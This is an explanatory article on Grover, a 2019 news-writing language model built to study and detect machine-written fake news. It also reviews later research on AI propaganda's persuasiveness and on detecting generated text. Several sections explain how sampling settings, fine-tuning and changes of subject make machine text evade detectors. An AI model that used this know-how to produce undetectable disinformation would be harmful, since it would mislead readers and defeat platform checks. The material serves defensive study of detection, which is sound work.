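# Grover and the use of text generators to detect machine-written fake news

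## What Grover was built for and how it writes an article

Grover is a language model that writes complete news articles on request, each with a headline, a byline, a date and a named outlet. Seven researchers at the University of Washington, some of them also at the Allen Institute for AI, built it in 2019 to study machine-written disinformation, which they expected but had barely seen. In their tests, a detector made from the same model recognised Grover's articles better than the other detectors they tested, and they took this as a reason to publish such models.

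Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues wrote in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that, as far as they knew, people still wrote most online disinformation by hand, either to earn advertising money from clicks or to spread propaganda. Language models could change that. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced earlier that year, produced realistic text, and a model that could also write on a chosen subject in the style of a chosen newspaper would suit a propagandist well. They called the likely product "neural fake news", after the neural networks that would write it. On their project page, *Grover* (2019), they said they aimed to detect it reliably enough to minimise its harm. "We have to be one step ahead of potential misuse," Yejin Choi, the group's senior professor, told the technology news site GeekWire.

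### The adversary and the verifier

Zellers and colleagues took their method from threat modelling in computer security, in which engineers work out who might attack, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can do before they build a defence. They treated fake news as a game between an adversary, who generates false stories, and a verifier, who tries to catch them. The stories must go viral or persuade, and they must look real to both readers and automatic checks. The verifier can read unlimited real news but has few fakes from any particular adversary, because a platform obtains examples only when it blocks an account or a site, and a new account has supplied none. Zellers and colleagues expected an arms race, so they set out to build the strongest attacker they could.

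*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) limits its scope to text-only news articles with purposefully false content. It first describes the verifier as sorting real stories from fake ones, but the detector trained for the paper sorts human-written articles from machine-written ones. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected to this in the published reviews, writing that the danger of such models lies in untrue text and that plenty of machine-written text is harmless. The final version keeps both descriptions, though it acknowledges that some news sites already publish truthful articles that software fills in from templates.

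### How a language model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Multiplying the probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of human text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts these tokens, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

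Grover writes one token at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. In open-ended writing, always looking for the most probable continuation tends to produce degenerate text. Drawing from the full vocabulary eventually picks an odd token, and the rest of the text has to follow from it. Grover mostly uses nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Suppose the candidates after "The minister announced her" are "resignation" at 50%, "decision" at 30% and "support" at 15%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 5%. With p set at 0.9, the model keeps those three and draws one of them in proportion to their probabilities.

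### From fields to an article

GPT-2 treats a document as a single run of text, so a user who wants it to write about a particular subject has to supply an opening for it to continue. This gives only crude control, and the result begins with human-written text. Zellers and colleagues instead split a news article into five fields: the domain (the website, which stands in for house style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Grover models their joint distribution, the probability of all five occurring together, so in principle it can fill in any field from any of the others. The name abbreviates "Generating aRticles by Only Viewing mEtadata Records", where metadata means everything except the body.

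A language model processes text from left to right. If it were trained only on one fixed order of fields, with the body last, it could write a body from a headline but would have no practical way to write a headline from a body, because it would have to account for every possible value of the missing fields. Training on every order would solve this, but five fields have 5! = 120 orders, and the model would have to learn them all.

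Grover's solution has two parts. Each field has its own pair of marker tokens, one for where it starts and one for where it ends. And for each training article, the program deals the fields at random into two sets, sorts each set into the standard order (domain, date, authors, headline, body) and places one set after the other. If the domain, headline and body fall into the first set and the date and authors into the second, the model sees the body before the byline and learns to predict an author from an article. Since every field goes into one of two sets, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to deal them. (Six of the 32 produce the plain standard order, so the distinct sequences number only 27.)

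The program also drops each field with 10% probability, and with 35% probability it drops everything but the body. This trains the model to work when some or all of the metadata is missing.

The user supplies any fields they like. The program sorts them, appends the start marker of the field to be generated and draws tokens until the model produces the matching end marker. The paper's main example begins with a domain, a date and a false headline claiming a link between vaccines and autism. Grover writes the body from these. It then generates an author and, using everything supplied and generated so far, writes a new headline that fits the article better than the user's.

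GeekWire tried the public version of Grover with a headline about Microsoft buying Nintendo and called the result "eerily realistic". The article opens like a wire report, with share prices and an unnamed source. But it gives the purchase price as about $60 billion in the first paragraph and, in an "update" a few lines later, as either $30 billion or at least $100 billion. It also cites the Xbox as an example of Microsoft's preference for avoiding hardware, although the Xbox is a games console.

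### Sizes and training data

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 except in how it handles fields. It comes in three sizes: Grover-Base with 124 million weights, Grover-Large with 355 million and Grover-Mega with 1.5 billion. Grover-Mega is as large as the biggest GPT-2.

No suitable collection of articles with metadata existed, so Grover's developers built one, RealNews, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept pages from the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed, extracted the fields from each page and removed duplicates, which left 120 gigabytes of text. They trained the model on articles from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles from April 2019, which it could not have seen in training.

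On the April articles, supplying the metadata lowered perplexity on the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and Grover-Mega reached 8.7. At the two smaller sizes, GPT-2 models did more than 5 points worse than Grover models. That larger gap is weak evidence about Grover's design, since GPT-2 was trained on general web text and Grover on news. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the result was obvious. The gain from metadata is a better test of the fields, and it is real but modest. The same reviewer called it "a good sanity check".

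### What the human raters judged

Zellers and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate four classes of 100 articles each. Two classes were written by people, one of news from outlets such as *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The New York Times*, and one of articles from sites the researchers classed as propaganda. The other two were articles Grover-Mega generated from the news articles' metadata and Grover's rewritten versions of the propaganda articles. Three workers scored each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness.

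Grover's ordinary news scored below human news for trustworthiness, but its versions of propaganda articles scored above the originals, averaging 2.42 against 2.19, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The authors checked whether Grover had strayed from the subject and found that it had, slightly. Raters gave the human propaganda 2.85 out of 3 for matching its headline and Grover's 2.64.

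The abstract summarizes this result by stating that people find Grover's articles "more trustworthy than human-written disinformation". The questions support a weaker claim, because workers weren't asked whether they believed what the articles claimed. For overall trustworthiness, they answered "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" For content, they rated whether the article made sense, and the top mark went to one that "reads coherently".

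The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the perplexity comparison argued that if a person rewrote propaganda in the style of *The New York Times*, its score would probably rise too, so the result might show only that style fools readers more than content does. The reviewer became more concerned after learning the exact questions from the reply to the reviews, because the questions were about the apparent source, with the article used as a proxy for it.

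The paper's examples support the reviewer's point. For a *Guardian* headline about Theresa May's planned "festival of Britain", Grover wrote an article that turned the festival into a conference, and raters still gave it full marks for style and content. In another example, Grover took an article against water fluoridation from the site Natural News, which raters had given 1.7 for trustworthiness, and rewrote it as a *Huffington Post* article. Such a large change of outlet could raise a trust score regardless of who wrote the article. It is unclear how typical this example was, because the paper describes the class as a whole as built from the propaganda sites' own metadata.

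The same reviewer called the choice of propaganda sites "at least controversial". The five sites were Breitbart, Infowars, WND, Big League Politics and Natural News. The list mixes outlets known for misinformation with outlets that have strong right-wing affiliations. Raters may have been reacting to a particular kind of partisan prose, and smoother writing might make less difference to propaganda that already reads like ordinary news.

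### Whether machine-written propaganda persuades

Favourable views of a message often accompany persuasion, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes from earlier research that improving people's opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes. Five years after Grover, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured attitudes directly in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, write three articles on each topic. Then they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

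| What respondents had read | Share agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best article per topic from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 alone came close to the professionals, and with a little human help it matched them. The last row calls for some caution because "best" means the article that persuaded most in this same survey, and picking the highest of three noisy results will overstate how well that article would do again.

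Only 38.7% of the survey's respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet reading it nearly doubled agreement. GPT-3's articles were rated at least as trustworthy as the originals but persuaded slightly fewer people. A rise from 2.19 to 2.42 on Grover's trustworthiness scale is therefore a poor guide to how many readers would come to accept a claim.

A later, real campaign was a closer parallel to Grover's rewriting. DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, copied other outlets' stories almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using a language model to rewrite them. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets increased agreement with their claims, with no significant difference between them, and respondents found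 the site equally credible in both periods. The study did not find the gain in trust seen with Grover's rewriting, although the comparison is imperfect because the site also changed many of its sources. The operators clearly gained volume, publishing 2.4 times as many articles a day as before.

Grover's raters never reported whether they believed the falsehoods they read. Stefkovics and Gere (2026) studied belief in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, in which some 27,000 people in 27 European countries judged short headlines about the war in Ukraine. On a four-point scale, they rated real news 0.45 points more credible than fake news, but machine-written items only 0.06 points more credible than human-written ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including Goldstein's,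 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though results varied widely from study to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that models can match human experts at writing static text. Telling readers that a machine wrote a message may not protect them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labels did not make messages about public policy less persuasive.

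Zellers and colleagues named dialogue agents as a threat but did not study them, and models have since become more persuasive than people in dialogue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that current models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers held the models to human typing speed and message length. Across the groups they tested, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and that a later correction undid the increase. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their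 participants five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift in opinion had shrunk to 1.9 points.

These findings may not hold outside a survey, where people aren't paid to read to the end. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence outside the laboratory of the effects that laboratories report, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. The campaigns may not aim to persuade. According to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, have therefore tracked how fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread through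 social media and into Google searches, rather than measuring trust or agreement.

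## How Grover detects its own articles

Grover's detector is a copy of the generator with one small addition and a short round of extra training. At every token, the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far and that the model normally uses to predict the next token. Zellers and colleagues put a special classification token at the end of each article and used the hidden state there, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole article only when it reaches the end. A linear layer, which computes weighted sums of those numbers, turns the hidden state into scores for two labels, Human and Machine.

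The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 labelled articles, half written by people and half by the generator. The generator wrote its half from the metadata of real articles from April 2019, and the human half consisted of other articles from the same month. The researchers kept a further 2,000 articles for choosing settings and 8,000 for the final test. Fine-tuning took about 1,600 steps, with 64 articles per step and ten passes through the data. Grover-Mega's original training took 800,000 steps, so almost everything the detector has learned about news comes from its training as a generator.

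A defender will rarely have the attacker's exact model, so the researchers used different checkpoints, or copies saved during training, for the two roles. The detector started from the checkpoint at 700,000 steps, while the generator was the one at 800,000. The researchers wanted minimal overlap between the two. When a NeurIPS reviewer asked how this achieved it, they conceded that overlap is hard to measure and pointed to tests in which the detector and generator had different sizes and so shared no weights. Those tests don't resolve the question for models of the same size. Two checkpoints from one training run are probably much more alike than a defender's model and an unknown attacker's would be.

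The tests took two forms. In the unpaired test, the detector labels a single article as real or generated. In the paired test, it receives two articles with the same metadata, one real and one generated, and has to give the generated one the higher Machine score. The paired test is easier because the detector only has to rank two articles, whereas labelling a single article requires a cut-off that works for every subject and outlet. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Grover-Mega scored 97.4% on its own articles in the paired test and 92.0% in the unpaired one. The unpaired results are more relevant to a platform checking a suspicious story, because it has no real article with the same metadata for comparison.

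### How much of the lead comes from size

The other detectors included GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that processes text in both directions and was built for tasks such as classification, not writing. Each was fine-tuned on the same examples. For every pairing of detector and generator, Zellers and colleagues tried six values of p between 0.9 and 1 and reported the one that was hardest for the detector. The table shows unpaired accuracy against Grover-Mega's articles, where guessing would score 50%. The final version of the paper revised some of the NeurIPS figures.

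| Detector | Weights | NeurIPS version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 70.1% | 71.3% |

The abstract contrasts Grover's 92% accuracy with 73% for the "best current discriminators". The 73% is BERT-Large's score in the NeurIPS version. In the final version, BERT-Large's score is 68.0% and GPT-2 is the best discriminator after Grover, at 70.1%, but the abstract still gives 73%.

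The larger problem with the comparison is that Grover-Mega has over four times as many weights as any rival, none of which had more than 355 million. At equal size, Grover leads GPT-2 by 9 points and BERT-Large by 12. The other 12 points of Grover-Mega's advantage appear only when Grover grows from 355 million weights to 1.5 billion. That gain can't be attributed to size alone, because only the larger detector comes from the generator's own training run. Among the smallest models, Grover leads by about 4 points.

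The results also suggest that a defender would sometimes do better with a much larger, unrelated detector than with one related to the attacker's generator. In the NeurIPS version, a Grover detector scored around 90% against a generator of its own size, at all three sizes. It scored above 98% against smaller generators and below 81% against larger ones. BERT-Large identified the smallest Grover's articles with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for the smallest Grover itself.

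Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. The GPT-2 detectors had learned from general web text. Zellers and colleagues adapted BERT to news by training it on RealNews, but used only about 13 million sequences (50,000 steps of 256), compared with some 410 million for Grover-Mega. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the result had less to do with Grover than with the proverb "it takes a thief to catch a thief", and expected that a GPT-2 trained on RealNews would detect its own articles better than Grover would. The researchers replied that they had tested the idea beyond Grover, because their news-trained BERT still did worse. But BERT doesn't generate articles, so the experiment the reviewer had in mind remained undone.

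The researchers were surprised that BERT lost to Grover. Models that process text in both directions led the standard language-understanding benchmarks at the time, while a left-to-right model uses only the preceding text at each position. They concluded that a detector needs an "inductive bias" similar to the generator's, meaning a similar built-in tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others. But OpenAI soon found that RoBERTa, a two-directional model derived from BERT, detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 did.

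### Detection with few examples

All these detectors had been trained on 5,000 articles from the same generator that they were tested on. A platform that has just discovered a new campaign might have only a few dozen articles from it. To simulate this, Zellers and colleagues replaced most of the Grover-Mega articles in the training set with articles from a smaller Grover. They also assumed that the defender did not know the attacker's value of p, which was 0.96, so they generated each of the smaller model's articles at a random p between 0.9 and 1.

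The detector was about 78% accurate when 16 to 256 of the machine-written articles in its training set came from Grover-Mega and the rest from Grover-Large. Without the Grover-Large articles, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 92% as the share of Grover-Mega articles increased, and reached as high as 98% with a training set larger than the original 5,000.

For the early days of a campaign, 78% is a better estimate of detection accuracy than 92%. Even that figure comes from a case that favours the defender, because the substitute articles came from a model with the same design and training data as the attacker's. If the attacker had privately fine-tuned a generator, the defender would have a poorer substitute.

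Grover's detector also recognised news written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy after training only on Grover's articles, which Rowan Zellers described as "a completely zero-shot setting" in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). The result shows that the detector had learned more than patterns specific to one model. But the 96% is higher than Grover's score on its own articles, which suggests that GPT-2's news was easier to spot. The paper reports the figure in a footnote that doesn't say how GPT-2 sampled its text. The footnote also gives no score for GPT-2 as a detector on the same articles, although a reviewer had asked how Grover compared with other models at detecting those models' own text.

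### Why the detector works

According to "Defending Against Neural Fake News", a generator can avoid one kind of trace only by leaving another. The first kind of trace comes from exposure bias. Grover trains only on human text, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including any odd tokens. The context then looks less and less like its training text, and its predictions get worse.

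Zellers and colleagues had Grover-Mega compute perplexity at each position in human articles, in its own articles generated without truncation (p = 1), and in its own articles generated at p = 0.96. The untruncated articles had higher perplexity than the human ones, and the gap widened as the articles went on and Grover drifted away from human prose. At p = 0.96, perplexity was lower and grew less than without truncation.

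Nucleus sampling thus limits the drift, but people do use the improbable tail that it cuts off. A reporter will now and then choose a word that the model considers very unlikely. If a human writer's next token falls inside the nucleus with probability p at every step, the probability that a whole text of n tokens stays inside is

pⁿ

With p = 0.96, a 20-token human sentence contains no tokens from the tail 44% of the time, because 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44. For 100 tokens, the probability falls to 1.7%. For 1,024 tokens, the maximum length in Grover's detection tests, it is below one in a quintillion. An average human article of that length would contain about 41 tokens from the tail, while Grover's would contain none. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" also reports that longer articles are easier to detect, which is consistent with this calculation.

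The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a set of tokens a combined probability of 96%, people choose from that set 96% of the time, whatever the preceding text. This is only approximately true. The nucleus must hold a probability of at least p and usually holds somewhat more, so human text would stay inside it more often than pⁿ implies. But Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) found in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* that real models are overconfident. When they ran Meta's OPT models on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the actual next word fell inside the nucleus at p = 0.9 less than 90% of the time, and the shortfall was largest where the model was most certain. If Grover is also overconfident, human text leaves its nucleus more often than the formula implies. Neither correction changes the conclusion for a full-length article.

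Since too little truncation and too much both leave traces, detection should be hardest somewhere in between. For Grover-Mega's articles, the hardest range was roughly p = 0.94 to 0.98, though the NeurIPS version put the lower end at 0.92. BERT-Large had most difficulty at a considerably lower p than Grover-Large did. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes this to differences in how the detectors rank tokens. The generator's own probabilities determine which tokens get cut, so a detector that ranks tokens in much the same order can detect that those at the bottom of its ranking are missing. If a detector ranks them differently, the missing tokens are scattered through its ranking, some of them quite high up, and leave no clear gap. Cutting off more of the tail therefore does little to help BERT detect the articles.

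Later work supports the idea of a trade-off. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, had one of Meta's Llama models write texts under 37 sampling settings. Human texts had an average perplexity of about 14, compared with 38 for the model's untruncated texts and 10 for those written at p = 0.9. Truncation therefore took the text from more surprising than human writing to more predictable, much as it had with Grover.

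They also ran Binoculars, a detector that needs no training examples and treats unusually predictable text as machine-written. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Binoculars scored 0.998 at p = 0.7 and 0.973 at p = 0.9, but only 0.64 when the generator could draw from its 1,000 most probable tokens. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, to just 1.1, the score fell to 0.02, meaning that Binoculars almost always ranked the human text as more machine-like. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar decline across its detectors as p rises from 0.84 to 1. A trained detector like Grover's has an advantage here because it can learn from examples to treat both unusually predictable and unusually erratic text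 as signs of a machine.

The truncation account is incomplete. If the detector could reconstruct the generator's nucleus exactly, it could label an article human as soon as one token fell outside it, and it would almost never be wrong on full-length articles. Grover-Mega's detector is wrong on about one article in twelve. Either it detects the missing tail only weakly or it relies partly on other clues, and the paper does not establish which. Some of the clues are simple enough that FastText, a classifier that looks only at words and short phrases, reached 63.8% accuracy.

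The NeurIPS reviewer who had asked about the checkpoints made a similar complaint, writing that the analysis "does not meaningfully explain" how the detector recognises truncated text, and that it conflated how Grover spots machine text with why it does so better than BERT. The reviewer also found the main result unsurprising, since a detector with access to the word probabilities behind a text should have an advantage. The authors promised to stop calling the result counterintuitive, but the abstract on their project page, *Grover*, still does.

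### What 92% means in use

Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as people upload them, as YouTube scans videos for pornography, with humans checking the results. Their tests were easier than that task would be, because the human-written articles used for training and testing came from the same collection and the same month. Dubois and colleagues showed how much such a match can matter. They trained a RoBERTa detector that was at least 95% accurate under every sampling setting, but its accuracy fell to 72% on average when they replaced the human-written test texts with news articles from a different source.

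Half the articles in Grover's tests were machine-written, a share that a platform is unlikely to see in its uploads. If 1% of 10,000 uploaded articles were machine-written and the detector classified 92% of each kind correctly, it would flag 92 of the 100 machine-written articles and 792 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about one in ten of those 884 flags would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag nearly all 100 machine-written articles and about 10 human ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be correct.

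A platform could set a stricter cut-off, which would reduce false alarms but miss more machine-written articles. It is unclear how well this would work for Grover, because the paper reports only accuracy, not the detection rate at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. Its authors warned on their project page that performance "might degrade in practice" and that mistakes of either kind have serious consequences.

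In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a deployed detection system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy across a variety of generated text. Its research had found that existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s, and that an attacker could reduce their accuracy further by fine-tuning the generator. OpenAI therefore wanted platforms to combine statistical detection with human judgement and metadata about the text.

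## Whether a generator is its own best detector

OpenAI released the full-sized GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, in November 2019, along with code for a detector of its text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the detector as a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and does not normally write text. It labelled text from the full-sized GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and it consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of its own size. Solaiman and colleagues called this "in part contrary" to Grover's result.

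The experiments differ enough that both results can be right. Zellers and colleagues tested on news, at the value of p that was hardest for each detector. OpenAI's researchers used general web text, and for nucleus sampling they drew p at random between 0.8 and 1, which includes settings that are easier to detect. They also compared models of equal size, and the larger RoBERTa had only 356 million weights. A fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights might have done better.

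Training data may explain more of the difference. BERT, which did worse than Grover, was trained on books and Wikipedia and then fairly briefly on news. RoBERTa was trained on much more data, including a large news collection and a public re-creation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. The two-directional model was the better detector when its training data resembled the generator's. This is evidence against the idea that a detector needs the generator's inductive bias, and it suggests that Grover beat BERT partly because Grover had trained on more news.

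The choice of fine-tuning examples also strongly affected accuracy. One RoBERTa detector was trained on text that the largest GPT-2 model generated by sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. It was 99.1% accurate on other text generated this way, but only 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, on text the same model sampled from all possible tokens. When RoBERTa was trained on nucleus-sampled text instead, it was at least 94% accurate on nucleus-sampled text and on both other kinds. GPT-2 without fine-tuning detected its own 40-token text with 83% to 85% accuracy, using only the total probability it assigned to each text. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs did better, at 93%.

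### Detection by likelihood

A defender with no examples to train on can still use a language model's probabilities. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested how closely the model has to match the generator for this to work. Their method relies on the tendency of a model's own text to sit near a local peak of its probabilities, so that small changes make the text less probable. Human text sits at such a peak less often. They made altered copies of each text by removing about 15% of its tokens and having another model fill the gaps, then calculated

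d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(x̃₁) + … + log p(x̃ₖ)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the detector assigns to the original text, and x̃₁ to x̃ₖ are the k altered copies. If the original has a log-probability of −200 and the copies average −215, d is 15. The higher d is, the more likely it is that a machine wrote the text.

The researchers measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the ranking measure reported earlier for Binoculars. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

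One study tested 23 models as detectors of text from 15 generators. Generators were usually the best detectors of their own text, but often by a small margin. On text from Meta's OPT-6.7B, the model itself scored 0.91, smaller OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89, and a small GPT-2 scored 0.84. Across all the generators, OPT-125M, which has only 125 million weights, came within 0.07 of self-detection on average. Some partly trained copies of another small model, Pythia-160M, came within 0.05.

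Small models did well because they gave higher values of d to text from models of their own size or larger, and most of the generators were at least that large. Large models gave higher values only to text from other large models. They also fitted human writing more closely, which narrowed the gap between human and machine text. Larger detectors had worked better with Grover, but the two findings are compatible because Grover's detectors learned from labelled examples, while Mireshghallah and colleagues applied a fixed formula.

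Cross-detection is most useful against closed models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's weights, so an outside defender cannot use them to calculate p(x) and needs a substitute model. The small OPT-125M scored 0.81 on ChatGPT's text, compared with 0.58 for the larger OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J-6B, another large model. But OPT-125M still ranked the human text as more machine-like in about one pair out of five.

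### What a defender needs to know

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) had less encouraging results for cross-detection in *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, a study of Italian news. They imitated websites that publish machine-written news to earn advertising money by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, a mostly English model, on 40,000 Italian articles. Native speakers could then tell the largest version's text from human news only 64% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned three newer models on Italian news and used each to detect text from all three, using the same comparison with altered copies. The table shows AUC.

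| Detector | Text by Llama-2-7B | Text by Llama-2-13B | Text by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

Here generators were clearly the best detectors of their own text. Even two Llama models fine-tuned on the same articles were poor detectors of each other's text. But every detector in the table has at least seven billion weights, and models of about that size were also the weakest cross-detectors in the 2023 study, so a much smaller model might have done better.

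Self-detection requires the generator's token probabilities, which a content farm has no reason to provide. Puccetti and colleagues tried two ways around this. They first fine-tuned the same base model on about 4,000 similar articles, 3% of the original number. This gave an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, but the defender has to know which base model the site uses. They also trained a multilingual version of RoBERTa on labelled examples, which requires no knowledge of the generator. With 8,000 texts, half of them machine-written, it reached 84% to 92% accuracy. With 2,000 it was mostly close to chance, so a site could publish a thousand articles before this kind of detector became useful. They concluded that there was no practical way to catch such sites.

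### Asking current models

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zellers and colleagues wanted Grover compared with other generators "in all directions". Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, made such a comparison with 15 general-purpose models, but prompted them instead of fine-tuning them. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, then judged its own texts, the other models' texts and 1,000 human ones.

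None of the 15 models scored highest on its own text. Four were significantly better at detecting their own text than text from other models of the same generation, and three were significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector overall, with a mean accuracy of 99.2%, but its lowest score, 94.2%, was on its own text. GPT-5.5 scored higher on Gemini's text, at 98.8%.

The detector's release date made far more difference. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52.0% accuracy, those from 2024–25 averaged 60.5%, and those from 2026 averaged 93.7%. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) concludes from tests of a prompted Mistral-7B that a model cannot reliably detect its own output. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weakness of particular models, many of them older.

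Prompting tests a weaker version of the claim about Grover, because a prompted model has only the text and an instruction, without the fine-tuning Grover's detector had. Still, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that a prompted Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Its accuracy was at most 35% for eight other developers; for example, it usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

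### When the generator changes

An attacker who downloads a published model will often fine-tune it, so the model in use is related to the original but not identical. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an OpenAI partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They ran the output through Grover's public web detector, which had no examples from these models. Grover labelled only a small percentage of the texts as machine-written, a far lower share than for ordinary GPT-2 text.

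The Middlebury researchers still saw some value in this result. Grover almost always classified human text correctly, so they argued that one or two flagged texts per hundred from the same network would justify suspicion. This reasoning holds only if Grover flags human text much less often than that, and their sample was too small to show that it does.

Fine-tuning also weakens detection by the generator's own base model. When Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the original GPT-2's accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76%. In the Italian study, the unmodified Llama-2-13B detected text from its fine-tuned version with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.87 when the fine-tuned version detected its own text. The size of the loss varies. OpenAI's report also cites an experiment in which Grover reached 97% accuracy on Amazon reviews written by a fine-tuned GPT-2. Deliberate evasion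 can reduce accuracy further, including the accuracy of current commercial detectors.

A change of subject can have a similar effect. Every type of detector in *Detecting the Machine* lost 0.05 to 0.30 in AUC when the researchers trained it on one collection of texts and tested it on another. Fine-tuned RoBERTa was the most robust, with an AUC of 0.966 in one such test. For a defender facing an unknown generator, this robustness may matter more than a close match to any one model.

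### Machine-written and false

All the tests so far concern who or what wrote a text. The reviewer's complaint that machine-written text need not be untrue became the main objection in the NeurIPS meta-review, a summary of the reviewers' opinions. The concern was that the paper by Zellers and colleagues risked conflating "fake text" with "fake news".

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested the difference with Grover's own detector in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, fine-tuning Grover-Mega separately for each of the tasks below.

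| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human web text and GPT-2 text | 94% |
| Human articles and articles with one added GPT-2 sentence | 95% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers to questions about the news | 83% |
| True and false answers, all written by Grover | 71% |
| Human articles and the same kind of articles with two statements inverted | 53% |
| Human articles and the same kind of articles with ten statements inverted | 65% |

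To get the true and false answers, the researchers gave Grover CNN articles with questions about them, discarded nonsensical answers and checked the rest by hand. The detector's 71% accuracy probably overstates what it could learn about truth, because false answers tended to be longer and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

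The inverted articles came from *The New York Times*. The researchers removed the word "not" or "no" from some statements and added it to others, using GPT-2 to find plausible places. Nearly all of the text was still human-written, so a provenance detector that labels it human is correct, but it doesn't detect the false statements.

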